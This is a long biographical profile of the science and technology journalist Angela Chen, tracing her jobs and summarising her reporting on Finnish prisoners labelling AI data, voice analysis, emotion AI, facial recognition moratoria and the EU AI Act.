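# Angela Chen: science and technology journalist and author of "Ace"

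## Her career in staff pages and author biographies

Angela Chen is an American journalist and editor who has worked for The Wall Street Journal, the technology site The Verge, MIT Technology Review, WIRED and Vox. She also wrote *Ace: What Asexuality Reveals About Desire, Society, and the Meaning of Sex*, which Beacon Press published in 2020. "Ace" is short for "asexual" and refers to a person who does not experience sexual attraction, or to anyone on the wider asexual spectrum.

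For part of her career, Chen covered technology ethics, a beat that examines whom a technology harms or benefits, who controls it and what rules should govern it. The beat would include a report on which police forces can search the faces in photographs taken with a new phone, but not a review of the phone's camera. Chen described a similar focus in *Angela Chen*, a Uses This interview about the tools she works with, where she said she was "particularly interested in the intersection of emerging technology and ethics". Her examples were the medical humanities, which study medicine through fields such as history and philosophy, and tech policy on surveillance and labour.

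Most of the public information about her jobs comes from short author pages that magazines and conferences post and then rarely update. Few of these pages are dated, so most of the chronology has to be based on bylines, event listings and hiring announcements, which do have dates.

### The Wall Street Journal and The Verge

Chen first worked as a staff reporter at the Journal, where she found and wrote stories herself. Her later biographies omit the years she worked there and the subject she covered.

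Chen's career may have begun with a summer internship at The Wall Street Journal in 2013. An old list of interns from the Dow Jones News Fund, which trains student journalists and places them in newsrooms, includes an Angela Chen from the University of California, San Diego, who was assigned to the Journal. Her group trained in business reporting at New York University under Will Sutton. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, named Sutton as the programme's director for 2013 and said the training covered earnings reports, stock market listings and company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. That year is consistent with what Chen told Uses This, that she spent seven years in newsrooms before she went freelance full-time, as she was still on a magazine's staff in early 2020.

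However, another journalist named Angela Chen went to the same university. She is a news anchor at KESQ in Palm Springs, California, and according to a 2024–25 biography, she studied world literatures, writing and psychology at UC San Diego and took a master's degree at Columbia University's journalism school. She worked at television stations in New York, Bakersfield, San Diego, Reno and Houston, and her biography does not mention The Wall Street Journal. The author of *Ace* is therefore more likely to have been the intern, but this is not certain. The author's own biographies name no university or degree. The anchor's two degrees and Emmy awards could easily be credited to the author by mistake.

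Chen's move to The Verge has no exact date either. She was there by 13 October 2018, when she spoke at a conference for science writers. Her speaker biography, the ScienceWriters meeting's *Angela Chen*, described her as a science journalist at The Verge, formerly of the Journal, with a first book forthcoming from Beacon Press. The latest article in The Verge's author feed for Angela Chen, dated 30 May 2019, is an interview with the journalist David Epstein about the drawbacks of specialising early. Ten days earlier she published an interview about voice computing. Her last byline may not mark her last day at work, so it is safest to say that she left The Verge some time after late May 2019.

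Chen appears to have been a reporter throughout her time at The Verge. The site's page *Angela Chen* has "Former Reporter" under her name and "science reporter" in the text. The public radio programme Science Friday used the same title when she came on to discuss whether sleep apps help people sleep. Neither source mentions an editing post.

### Freelance work and the DATA column

Alongside these jobs, Chen wrote for other publications, including The Guardian, Smithsonian and The Chronicle of Higher Education, a newspaper about universities. Her biographies usually name the outlets but not the articles. Smithsonian Magazine's *Angela Chen* is more useful than most because it gives her specialities as "bioethics, asexuality, technology and education". Its list of places that had run her work omits The Verge, which suggests that it predates her job there. If so, Chen was presenting herself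 as a writer on ethics before an employer gave her an ethics beat, though the biography refers to the ethics of medicine and biology and lists technology separately.

Chen pursued that interest in a freelance piece for the literary site The Rumpus, which has an author page for her titled *Angela Chen*. She interviewed Alice Dreger, a historian of medicine, about Dreger's book *Galileo's Middle Finger*. They discussed the state of universities and how science relates to social justice, so the interview covered two of the four specialities on the Smithsonian list.

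Her column for the online magazine Catapult, DATA, was more personal. Its subject was "numbers, nerdery, and what it means to live an evidence-based life". Catapult's index lists eight columns between December 2017 and November 2018, and one more in September 2020. Few of the first eight involve technology. Chen wrote about having no best friend, her mother's failing memory, and the false belief that each person gets a fixed ration of good luck. In the column on radical honesty, she argued that people are biased both in how they see themselves and in the feedback they give others.

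Chen's column on fitness trackers, *How an Abundance of Fitness Data Keeps Me From Obsessing*, comes closest to her later beat. It opened with a product demonstration in which a $500 scanner weighed her and built a three-dimensional model of her body. She then recalled having an eating disorder at sixteen, when she recorded her weight and the calories she had eaten in a notebook every day. As an adult she wore a Fitbit and a running watch, and her scale sent its readings to her phone. Chen argued that all this data eased her old habit of obsessing over numbers. With hundreds of figures to look at, no single one could define her, and because they kept rising and falling, she stopped reading every dip as the start of a permanent decline.

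She did not offer this as a general rule. She cited research in which trackers measured heart rate inaccurately or hindered weight loss, and she quoted John Raglin, a kinesiology professor at Indiana University Bloomington, who told her that more information does not always bring more motivation. Raglin added that most people don't know how to put such numbers in context. The column barely addresses who else gets the data. Chen conceded that her "intimate information is now up for offer" in new ways, but in the same paragraph she returned to what the numbers had done for her. A technology ethics reporter would probably have built the article around that concession.

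By September 2020, Chen had changed her mind about relying on research data. In *Writing a Book About Asexuality Taught Me to Look for a Fate*, she explained that she used to consult surveys and studies where other people consult friends. This worked until she realised she was ace. Much of the research on relationships treats low sexual desire as a cause of break-ups, so the data seemed to predict that her life would go worse than other people's and that it would be her fault. A month before her book came out, she found a study of 366 couples in which higher desire, rather than well-matched desire, was associated with greater satisfaction. At first she felt as if it had undone years of work, but then she questioned what an average over 366 couples could tell her about her own chances.

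Part of her answer came from the aces she had interviewed. James, a programmer in Seattle, told her that realising he was ace had felt like a loss because he had wanted a "normal" life. He was now in a relationship with an ace woman in which neither of them had to go through the motions. Chen wrote that one case had no statistical weight against the surveys, but she had had none before, and one was enough to show that such a life was possible. She also called her old reliance on statistics "the product of privilege", because it had worked for her until she reached the part of life in which she was most unusual.

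Chen turned to technology ethics before she wrote this column, although its question of whom a set of numbers disadvantages is very close to asking whom a technology harms. She already held an ethics post at the start of 2020, months before the column appeared. Her book could better explain the turn, because by her account she had begun writing it three years earlier, well before she held that post. She says the book changed how she thinks about relationships and data, but she does not connect it to her choice of beat.

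### MIT Technology Review

Chen became an editor at MIT Technology Review. On her staff page, *Angela Chen*, she listed her subject as ethics and policy, with a focus on surveillance, labour and disinformation.

Below that description are ten of her stories, dated from 10 January to 29 February 2020, which cover a fairly wide range of subjects. Three concern proposals to regulate artificial intelligence or to halt facial recognition, software that identifies or verifies people from images of their faces. Another three deal with the new coronavirus, including one on volunteers in China who were working around censorship and one on a Chinese app with possible side effects. One story covers emotion AI, software that supposedly infers feelings from a face or a voice, and another covers a social network that offered access to the rich. The remaining two are about Jeffrey Epstein, the sex offender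 whose money MIT had accepted. In these, Chen was reporting on the university that owned her magazine.

Sources differ on Chen's job title at MIT Technology Review. Ahmed (2021) wrote in *Wired hires Chen as senior editor* that she had been a "staff reporter" at The Wall Street Journal, The Verge and MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review's own staff list, *Our Team*, is the better authority on her title there, and it lists her as "Senior Editor, Policy and Ethics". The magazine clearly distinguished between reporters and editors, since the same list has Karen Hao as senior reporter for AI and Will Douglas Heaven as senior editor for AI. Ahmed probably used one title for all three jobs to save words. The slip is easy to understand because Chen, with ten bylines in seven weeks, was still producing stories at something like a reporter's pace. Creative Nonfiction's biography, *Angela Chen*,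 avoids the problem by describing her as "on staff" at all three.

Chen had joined MIT Technology Review by 10 January 2020, but the exact dates she started and left are unknown. A later staff list, in the magazine's *Our mission*, includes a team for pandemic technology and no longer includes Chen. By then Eileen Guo, the magazine's senior reporter for tech policy, ethics and social issues, was covering many of the same subjects.

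### Freelancing, WIRED and Vox

Chen's decision to freelance full-time, which she described to Uses This, most likely came after MIT Technology Review and before WIRED. She already introduced herself in that interview as author of *Ace*, and seven years from a start in 2013 would end in 2020. She said she wanted to write at different lengths and in different styles. Although she had written at Catapult about the limits of data, she still tracked her own work. She worked in 25-minute stretches and logged the number in Beeminder, a service that charted her progress and warned her when she fell behind. She also paid for Otter, which uses AI to transcribe recorded interviews. She was "a little iffy" about its privacy policies and the transcripts were imperfect, but she used it because it made checking quotations much quicker.

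She kept writing about technology policy without a staff job. On 20 May 2021 she published an article on the European Union's artificial intelligence law, which had been proposed a month earlier. The accompanying biography, Green European Journal's *Angela Chen*, calls her "a journalist and editor" and names no current employer. She was also editing in these months. She told Uses This that she kept a planning board for articles she was editing, and Ahmed noted that she was a contributing editor at Catapult and took on private editing work.

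In a notice of 18 August 2021, Ahmed announced that Chen had joined WIRED as a senior editor in charge of Ideas, the magazine's section for essays and argument. At MIT Technology Review she had covered a subject under her own name, but her new job was to run a section. Section editors choose writers and rework their drafts, and readers seldom learn who did that work. Neither that notice nor the later one about her departure names an essay she edited. The essays published in Ideas during those years are therefore not a reliable guide to her own opinions.

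She stayed for about three years. Agility PR's *Vox Hires Angela Chen as Senior Editor* (2024) reported that the news site Vox announced on 8 August 2024 that she would start on 19 August as a senior editor on its policy, politics and ideas team. She was returning to Vox Media, which also owns The Verge. Agility PR listed poverty, reproductive rights, housing, the care economy and guns as subjects for the new job, but not technology.

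## Reporting on science, AI and labour at The Verge

### Science stories

The last ten articles in The Verge's feed for Chen run from 19 April to 30 May 2019. Five are interviews with authors, four report new scientific studies, and one surveys marijuana law in the United States.

One of the four study reports, from 4 May, was about depression and sad music. Researchers at the University of South Florida played classical clips to 76 female undergraduates, half of whom had been diagnosed with depression. The sad pieces included Samuel Barber's "Adagio for Strings", and the happy ones included Jacques Offenbach's "Infernal Gallop". As in a 2015 study, the students with depression said they would rather hear the sad music. The researchers then played new clips and asked the students how each one made them feel. Those with depression again preferred the sad music, and they said it made them feel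 happier.

Chen told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" because the study was small and included only female undergraduates. She added that psychologists rely too heavily on subjects from rich Western countries, and that music with words might have a different effect. But her opening sentence said that people with depression listen to sad music "because it makes them feel better". The researchers chose the clips, so the experiment could show how the music affected the students but not why people with depression choose it at home. Chen conceded later in the article that there was little detail about their reasons.

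In a 23 April report on how long Americans sit, Chen warned that sitting might be a symptom of other problems rather than a cause of bad health, since unemployed people may sit a lot but also face stress and money worries. She also wrote that sitting time had risen by about an hour a day, but the figures she gave, 6.4 and 8.2 hours, are nearly two hours apart. She had probably paired the average for adults with the average for teenagers.

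Chen asked Emily Oster, a health economist at Brown University, about the quality of evidence in an interview about Oster's book on parenting. Oster explained that mothers who breastfeed differ from mothers who do not, so a gap in their children's IQ may come from the families rather than the milk. Comparisons between siblings reduce this problem, and randomised trials reduce it further. Oster added that even a very good study usually finds only an average effect, which can hide large benefits for some children and harm to others. Chen later raised the same doubt about relationship studies in her last Catapult column.

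### Prisoners labelling data for Vainu

Chen's best-known AI story at The Verge apparently began with a pitch to the site from a public relations representative, who described a partnership between a startup and the Finnish prison system as "an opportunity for inmates to have a job that can empower them". Chen published the story, *Inmates in Finland are training AI as part of prison labor*, on 28 March 2019, with the line "Empowerment or exploitation?" above her name.

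The startup, Vainu, was building a database of companies to help businesses find contractors. Its software had to work out, for example, whether an article mentioning "apple" was about the technology company or a fruit company. To train it, people had to read articles and mark the right answer. This is data labelling, or tagging text, images or sound to train AI systems.

Vainu used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, to label English texts. Vainu's co-founder Tuomas Rasila told Chen that the marketplace was of little use for Finnish, and the company had only one trainee labelling Finnish texts. Vainu happened to share a building with the headquarters of the Criminal Sanctions Agency, which ran Finland's prisons, and the founders thought of having inmates do the labelling. They shipped ten computers to one prison in Helsinki and one in Turku.

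Vainu paid the agency for each completed task, at about the price it would have paid on Mechanical Turk. The agency chose the inmates and decided how much of the money they received. Chen gave no figure for what a prisoner earned, but towards the end of her article she treated Vainu's payment as the prisoners' wage, writing that they were getting "a similar wage as on Mechanical Turk".

Satu Rahkila, a senior specialist at the agency, described the work in a conference presentation that May, *Prisoners Involved in the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. Prisoners read a text and answered questions such as whether it concerned a company acquisition. Several people answered each question to make the training data more reliable. In another task, prisoners coloured organisations green, places yellow, people red and job titles violet. "Helsinki" was usually a place, but it was an organisation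 in a sentence about the city hiring 1,000 summer workers. The computers could open only Vainu's task pages, and the company did not learn which prisoner had done which task.

Rasila estimated that slightly fewer than 100 prisoners were working on the project for a few hours a day. That is hard to reconcile with ten computers, since 100 people working two hours each would need every machine for twenty hours a day. Rahkila said that prisoners shared the workstations, but she also said, two months after Chen's article, that one of the two prisons had only just started. Rasila may have been counting everyone who had tried the work. Chen attributed the number to him, and the agency had not answered her request for comment.

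Supporters of the scheme said it taught useful skills. Rasila said that demand for people to train AI was growing around the world, and that laptop work was safer than metalwork, where inmates can turn tools into weapons. Rahkila argued that labelling was more demanding than packing screws, suited prisoners who could not join a workshop or were serving short sentences, and could help people who were afraid of computers. Vainu's announcement, which the trade site SalesTech Star published as *Prison Inmates to Develop NLP for B2B Sales*, called the inmates volunteers. They may have volunteered for this job, but Chen noted that Finnish prisoners generally have to work or do vocational training.

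Rasila weakened his argument by telling Chen that the tasks had "zero learning curve" and required only literacy. Chen herself wrote that this "calls into question how useful this skill is". The objection applies less to the agency's argument, because a prisoner can become more comfortable with computers without ever labelling data again.

Two academics gave Chen stronger criticisms. Sarah T. Roberts, a professor of information science at the University of California, Los Angeles, called such jobs "rote, menial, and repetitive". She said a university ethics board would not let a researcher work with prisoners this way. Roberts also pointed out that matching Mechanical Turk was a low standard, and Chen cited a paper that put the median wage there at $2 an hour. Lilly Irani, a professor of communication at the University of California, San Diego, saw nothing special about AI in the story. She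 was more surprised by the publicity, and said hype about AI allowed people to "masquerade really old forms of labor exploitation as 'reforming prisons'".

Chen's article *Inmates in Finland are training AI as part of prison labor* (2019) changed after publication. The opening of the first version, which survives in an anonymous blog's repost, said that experts thought the scheme played into "the exploitative economics of prisoners being required to work for very low wages". In the later version, the experts instead call the claim of job training "more evidence of hype around the promises of AI". A note dated 1 April says only that the update added information about the Finnish penal system.

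The new opening fits her evidence better, because she had the publicity pitch but no figure for the prisoners' pay. The background on Finland is less applicable to the pilot. Chen explained that about a third of the country's prisons are open ones, where inmates live and work much like other citizens, but according to Rahkila both prisons in the pilot were closed.

### The later scheme at Metroc

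Other outlets picked up the story quickly. Fortune (2019) credited The Verge the same day and quoted the agency on rehabilitation, and TechSpot suggested that work is one of the less destructive parts of prison life. Futurism was harsher, saying in *Cheap As Free*, under the heading "Cheap Labor", that Vainu got "more bang for its buck" from the prisons. But Chen had reported that the price per task was about the same, and that Vainu lacked Finnish speakers.

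The agency tried again in 2022 with Metroc, a Finnish company that makes software for the construction industry. Its announcement, *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons*, promised 12 workstations in four prisons and the same allowance as for other prison work. Inmates learned the basics of the industry, then answered questions such as whether a document included an approved building permit. A year later, the prison service reported in *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence* that all parties were satisfied. The release quotes officials, Metroc's chief executive and a professor, but no prisoners. It says that eleven women had taken part at Hämeenlinna Prison and that some prisoners had later completed a basic university course on AI.

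WIRED brought the Metroc scheme to a wider audience in 2023. Chen was running the magazine's Ideas section by then, but there is no sign that she worked on the story. According to an analysis published by McMaster University that November, the pay was €1.54 an hour, and Metroc would struggle to find other Finns willing to work for so little. In *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers to improve accuracy* (2024), a prisoner told Roselyne Min of Euronews that the pay had risen from €3 to €4.62 a day, which is €1.54 an hour for the usual three-hour session. Pia Puolakka of the prison service told Min that this was fair because it matched the pay for other prison work and inmates do not pay for food or housing.

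The scheme had a friendlier reception in Finland. Tuukka Lehtiniemi, a University of Helsinki researcher whom WIRED had interviewed, replied to the magazine in *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?*. He thought the article explained the background well but gave the impression of "a looming threat", although every Finn it quoted spoke positively about the project. A Human Rights Watch researcher had asked in the article what would stop companies from sending traumatic material to prisoners. Lehtiniemi answered that the rules that already protect inmates from toxic chemicals and harmful medical experiments would also apply.

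That is a reasonable defence of Finland, but it is much less reassuring about countries with weaker prison rules. Oğuz Alyanak of Fairwork, an Oxford project on working conditions, told Min that strict regulation can also keep problems out of public view, though he was not commenting on the Finnish case. Min's own interview shows the difficulty, because the prison service passed her questions to one inmate, under the name Robin, and translated the answers. Robin was still frank, saying the work was a way "to pass the time and to get money" but had also taught them what AI is.

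Min's September 2024 report is the most recent clear account of the scheme in operation, and it is uncertain whether the scheme continued into 2026. It was always likely to stay small. Finland had only about 3,000 people in closed prisons, and Metroc's staff, including its founder, were doing some of the labelling themselves. Lehtiniemi told Min that companies needing large amounts of Finnish data would "have to look elsewhere than the prisons".

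### What companies hear in a voice

The Verge published Chen's feature *Why companies want to mine the secrets in your voice* on 14 March 2019, two weeks before the Vainu story. Its main example was Voicesense, an Israeli company that claimed it could tell from someone's speech whether they would default on a loan, buy a more expensive product or be the best candidate for a job. Yoav Degani, the company's chief executive, told Chen that Voicesense could produce "a complete personality profile".

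This kind of software analyses how people speak rather than what they say. Engineers collect recordings from two groups, such as people with and without anxiety, and use them to train an algorithm to spot differences in tone, speed, emphasis and pauses. The algorithm can then sort new recordings into one group or the other.

Degani gave Chen the results of a test with a large European bank, which had supplied recordings of a few thousand debtors and already knew who had defaulted. Six per cent of the people the algorithm rated low risk had defaulted, compared with 27 per cent of those it rated high risk. In a separate test on temporary employees, 13 per cent of the low-risk group left their jobs, compared with 39 per cent of the high-risk group.

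These are large differences, but 73 per cent of the "high-risk" debtors had not defaulted. A bank that rejected all of them would have turned away almost three good borrowers for every bad one. The figures came from the company, and the feature does not compare them with an ordinary credit score, so readers cannot tell whether the voice analysis gave the bank anything new. Satrajit Ghosh, a research scientist at MIT who works on voice analysis for mental health, told Chen that the uses were plausible, but he would not accept such a claim without proof that the company had tested it on enough people from a diverse population.

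Chen's reporting on the medical uses was more hopeful. Patients using a system called CompanionMx recorded audio diaries, which the software scored for signs such as depressed mood and fatigue, and their doctors were shown the results. David Ahern, who was helping to lead a clinical trial of the system, hoped it could become an early-warning system for people at risk of relapse. He said researchers did not yet know which part of it helped most.

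Later research supports Ghosh's caution. In 2024 Harry Coppock and colleagues published a study of whether algorithms could detect COVID-19 from recordings of more than 67,000 people in the UK. The algorithms first scored about 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the researchers compared infected and uninfected people with similar symptoms, the score fell to about 0.62. A model that seems to predict loan defaults from borrowers' voices could likewise be detecting their age, region or class.

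That possibility makes the feature's warnings about discrimination more serious. Robert D'Ovidio, a criminology professor at Drexel University, described a mortgage company that detects signs of heart disease in a caller's voice and treats the caller as a worse risk. He wanted companies to at least tell people when they use such analysis. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Chen that a few states, including Illinois, already had laws protecting biometric data such as voice. He added that racial and gender bias is a problem throughout machine learning, including in software that reads résumés.

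### Interviews with authors

Chen returned to the subject on 20 May, when she interviewed James Vlahos about *Talk to Me*, his book on voice computing. She asked how much people should worry about privacy and the "types of analyses that can be done with voice", and linked those words to her own feature. Vlahos said the privacy concerns were real but that it was unfair to treat voice devices as worse than smartphones. He compared how much access each device gives a company to someone's home, which did not answer Chen's question about what a company can infer from a recording.

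Chen also asked Vlahos who might benefit most from voice assistants, and raised the debate over why they tend to have female voices. Vlahos expected a similar debate about race. His larger worry was that an assistant reads out one answer instead of listing ten links as a search page does, which gives a company such as Google great power over what people believe.

Chen's interviews are weaker evidence of her interests than her features, since the authors had recent books to promote, but the questions were hers. In April she spoke to the artist Jenny Odell about *How to Do Nothing*, a book on resisting the companies that compete for people's attention. Chen said she too had grown up near Cupertino, in the San Francisco Bay Area, and had left "just about as soon as I could". She asked how to judge "when technology brings us closer to the world versus further away". Odell said she favoured tools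 that reveal more about what people are looking at, such as binoculars or an app for identifying plants.

Chen also asked Odell what was missing from the argument that technology companies should be responsible for directing people's attention ethically. Odell replied that the argument treats attention as a uniform currency, when people can learn to pay attention in deeper and more varied ways.

On 13 May, Chen published the interview closest to the Vainu story, with Mary L. Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft Research. Gray and her colleague Siddharth Suri had written *Ghost Work*, about the hidden labour behind technology platforms, including data labelling, content moderation and captioning. When Gray asked engineers at Microsoft who did this work for them, some did not know and others said they did not want to know.

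Chen asked "who are the people doing ghost work?" Gray said that most had been to college, often as the first in their families, but lacked the connections that lead to full-time jobs. On the four platforms she and Suri studied, 10 to 15 per cent of the workers did most of the work and pieced together the equivalent of a full-time salary. A larger group of regulars, many of them caregivers or students, could step in when needed. Many others tried a task or two and left, often because they had no peers to help them and found the work exhausting.

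When Gray said that businesses should take responsibility for these workers, Chen objected, "But companies aren't doing that." Gray blamed companies' belief that they would need the workers only until they could automate the job. When Chen asked for policy suggestions, Gray proposed that companies keep a public record of everyone who contributes to a product, as clothing brands had begun to do for factories in Bangladesh, and provide basic benefits to all workers, whether or not they were employees.

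Gray predicted that the tasks would change but that AI would still need people to label data, because language and style keep changing. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) found that underpaid people on online platforms still do most of the labour needed to produce AI. Jason Koebler reported in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) that Kenyan data workers have begun to organise through the Data Labelers Association.

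## Reporting on facial recognition and AI regulation

On her MIT Technology Review staff page, Chen described her beat as ethics and policy, focused on surveillance, labour and disinformation. She gave no reason for taking the post on that page, in her later biographies or in her interview with Uses This.

Chen's first two stories on facial recognition for MIT Technology Review, both from January 2020, were about proposals to stop using it. The magazine already covered the subject regularly. In late 2019, Charlotte Jee reported a policy adviser's prediction that US city bans would spread to the states and then to the federal level, and Karen Hao covered a US government study that found racial bias in most systems.

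### Two proposals to halt facial recognition

On 17 January, Chen reported that the European Union might ban facial recognition in public places for up to five years. The European Commission, the EU's executive, raised the idea in a leaked draft of a white paper, a document that presents proposals before the Commission writes a law. A ban would give researchers and policymakers time to study the technology and decide how to regulate it.

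In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2020), a site that comments on AI news, Chen herself asked whether a temporary ban was a good idea and answered "Yes". She pointed to the "breakneck pace" at which European police forces and supermarkets were adopting the technology, and argued that it was safer to assess the effects first than to undo them later. In her stories on Vainu and on voice analysis, she had mostly left such judgements to the people she interviewed.

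She also mentioned that France and Sweden had recently stopped schools from installing facial recognition. That example slightly weakens the case for a new ban, because regulators in both countries had relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's existing privacy law. In the leaked draft, the Commission also preferred making full use of the GDPR to a ban, according to Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas*. Samsel (2020), in *European Union Contemplates Banning Facial Recognition For Three To Five Years*, reported that the Commission took this view because a ban would be a "far-reaching measure" that could stifle the technology's development.

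Ten days later, Chen covered a letter in which 40 groups asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism measures, for a US moratorium on facial recognition. EFF (2020), a digital rights group that signed the letter, named Color of Change and the Council on American-Islamic Relations among the other signatories. The board had already agreed to examine facial recognition in aviation, but Biometric Update reported that the groups considered its use in public spaces more pressing. They cited the EU's possible moratorium as an appropriate response, although the Commission was inclined to reject it.

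The groups wrote that they did not believe better accuracy "would justify further deployment", and they treated bias in current systems as an additional reason for a moratorium. Even a system that never made a mistake would let the police follow a person from a protest to a clinic.

The letter did not lead to a federal moratorium, and a coalition asked for one again in February 2021. The second letter, published by Freedom House (2021), gave more weight to errors. It named Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Nijeer Parks, three Black men whom police had wrongly arrested after false matches. It also cited a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and colleagues, in which commercial systems misclassified the faces of Black women up to a third of the time.

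### Emotion AI

On 14 February, Chen and Hao published a story on emotion AI that centred on researchers in the field who were unhappy with what companies were selling. One of these companies, HireVue, claimed that its software could calculate a candidate's "employability score" from a video interview. In an extract reprinted in Ask The Headhunter's *Don’t fall for A.I. video interview during COVID crisis*, Chen and Hao wrote that no strong, peer-reviewed studies had shown that analysing posture or facial expressions helps employers pick the best workers. HireVue did not respond to their request for comment.

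The researchers first distinguished expressions from feelings. Software can detect "action units", movements of particular facial muscles, but a person may smile out of politeness or frown in concentration. Elisabeth André, a computing expert at the University of Augsburg, told the magazine that "no serious researcher" would claim to know what people are thinking from such movements. Curry (2020) added in *Emotion AI Researchers Question Accuracy, Call For Regulation* that researchers thought the software would also need other signals, such as heart rate and posture.

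Companies could ignore this difficulty because no regulator made them prove their claims. Many researchers told Chen and Hao that businesses were co-opting their work for products with little scientific basis. This harms the field because outsiders cannot easily tell careful research from these products when both are called emotion recognition, so the researchers' reputation also suffers when the products fail.

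Nuria Oliver, chief data scientist at the non-profit DataPop Alliance, suggested certification. She said that food and medicines are checked to make sure they are safe and do what their makers claim, but "we don't have the same processes for technology". The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, wanted a ban on emotion recognition in high-stakes decisions. Its co-director Meredith Whittaker said that research should continue but that commercial use was "hurting people right now", because the software's output could determine who gets access to resources.

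If no combination of signals reliably reveals feelings, no product could pass Oliver's test, and certification would keep them all off the market, much as a ban would. If some products do work, certification would let the companies selling them continue. The researchers also had a stake in certification, because it would protect their reputations. An applicant who loses a job because of bad software has a stronger complaint than a laboratory whose reputation suffers, but the headline and subheading emphasised the damage to the field.

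Curry's summary overstated how much the authorities had done. He wrote that Illinois had made it illegal to use AI analysis in a job interview, and that the Federal Trade Commission "has been tasked with" investigating HireVue. Chen and Hao had reported only that Illinois now regulated such analysis, and that someone had asked the commission to investigate. They said there was no word on whether it would.

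HireVue dropped facial analysis in 2021 after criticism from scholars and civil rights groups. But according to *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion*, it continued to assess candidates' tone of voice, which raises the same problem Chen had covered in her voice analysis feature. The researcher Noura Howell said that emotion AI had quietly shaped decisions in hiring, education, mental health and public safety in recent years (Georgia Tech, 2025). The University of Michigan School of Information also says its use in human resources is growing in the United States.

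The EU went further with its AI Act, adopted in 2024, which bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, as News Minimalist's *EU introduces guidelines to curb AI misuse by employers and law enforcement* noted. Employers in the EU therefore may not use software that scores applicants' feelings from video interviews. The ban does not cover shops that infer customers' emotions from their faces, although the Act classes such software as high-risk.

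The definition also leaves unclear whether a system counts as emotion recognition if it detects only a smile and a human then concludes that the person is happy. The law firm Bird & Bird raises this question, which recalls André's point about facial muscles. If such a system does not count, a company could sell software that reports smiles and leave its customers to infer emotions from them, which is the unreliable step.

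### The weakened guidelines

The Commission published its final white paper on 19 February 2020. In MIT Technology Review that day, Chen listed the legal requirements the Commission was considering. Companies would have to train AI on representative data, document how they developed it and provide human oversight, and people would have to know when they were dealing with an AI. The white paper dropped the proposed moratorium on facial recognition and called only for a "broad European debate".

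Chen quoted two critics. Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital policy at University College London, was not surprised by the change, because the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a political tactic. He was still disappointed, partly because an expert group advising the Commission had recently produced a similarly weak report. Frederike Kaltheuner, a tech policy fellow at Mozilla, objected that the proposals covered only "high-risk" AI and would not apply to advertising technology, which she said could have large effects that the GDPR was not addressing.

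Chen's story made the Commission's retreat look larger than it was. She wrote that the January draft had "suggested a moratorium", but the Commission had raised the idea and then argued against it. Campaigners were still angry. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* quoted Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, who warned against deploying mass surveillance before anyone fully understood its effects.

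### Coronavirus and other stories

Chen wrote three stories in February about how people and governments were using technology during the coronavirus outbreak. The first, on 2 February, was about volunteers in mainland China and Hong Kong who were recording events and trying to separate fact from rumour while the authorities suppressed information. Muyi Xiao, a producer at The New York Times, told the Columbia Journalism Review that she had joined a similar effort to archive Chinese reporting on the outbreak, after signs on social media that the government was about to tighten its rules for publications.

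On 13 February, Chen wrote about an app that told people in China whether they had been near someone with the virus. Users scanned a code with Alipay or WeChat and entered personal details, according to The Next Web's *Chinese government rolls out coronavirus ‘close contact detector’ app* (2020). The app advised those at risk to stay at home or tell local health authorities. Chen's headline warned of "unintended consequences". The conservative outlet Blaze Media cited the magazine in a more alarming article, *China's coronavirus contact tracker app could lead to forced quarantine*, which also raised the prospect of social exile.

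The last of the three, on 29 February, was about protective masks printed with the wearer's face so that facial recognition would still unlock their phone. The artist Danielle Baskin had started the project as a joke. She told Digital Trends that her website had 30,000 visits in a weekend and that 1,200 people had joined a waiting list. When Chen's story came out, the MIT Technology Review summary put orders in the thousands and described the masks as an art project that worked both with and against surveillance technology. Such a mask could also help someone else impersonate its owner.

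Chen's 10 January story on MIT's inquiry into its links with Jeffrey Epstein listed eight findings, including that university officials had at one point wanted to approve up to $10 million in donations from him. She published an update on 26 February.

These stories fit two of the three interests listed on her staff page, surveillance and disinformation. The third, labour, appears mainly in the emotion AI story, which discusses job applicants.

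### The interview with Sarah Chander

Chen returned to EU regulation as a freelancer in April 2021, a week after the Commission proposed the AI Act. She interviewed Sarah Chander, a senior policy adviser at EDRi, for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is affiliated with the German Greens. The foundation's *Digitalization* page dates the interview to 29 April, and the Green European Journal republished it on 20 May.

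The opinions in the interview are Chander's. Chen began by asking Chander whether she agreed with civil rights groups that the draft had too many loopholes, and later raised a criticism she had seen of self-assessment by developers. Chen did not ask Chander about the Commission's defence. Her most productive question was whether Chander wanted better safeguards or a ban, because in answering it Chander had to say which systems no safeguard could fix.

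#### Exceptions to the ban

The draft banned police from using live facial recognition in public, with exceptions. In *Automating Bias?* (Chen and Chander, 2021), Chander objected to the exception for counter-terrorism because European counter-terrorism measures had often singled out Muslim communities. She considered the exception for serious crime even wider. It covered rape and murder, but also "swindling", a term she did not understand. The Commission had borrowed its list from the European arrest warrant, a system for transferring suspects between EU countries.

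Europe's privacy regulators soon asked for much more than the Commission had offered. Meyer (2021) reported in *Europe’s privacy regulators call for a ban on facial recognition* that they wanted a full ban in all publicly accessible spaces, including shops and stadiums. The European Parliament later voted to remove the exceptions for live use. On Social Europe's *Sarah Chander* page, Chander and her colleague Ella Jakubowska praised the Parliament for standing firm against mass surveillance but said it had left other gaps in people's rights.

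National governments then won exceptions back in negotiations. Under the final Act, police may use live facial recognition in public to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in 16 listed types of serious crime. Swindling is no longer on the list. Police generally need approval from a court or an independent authority first, but in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours.

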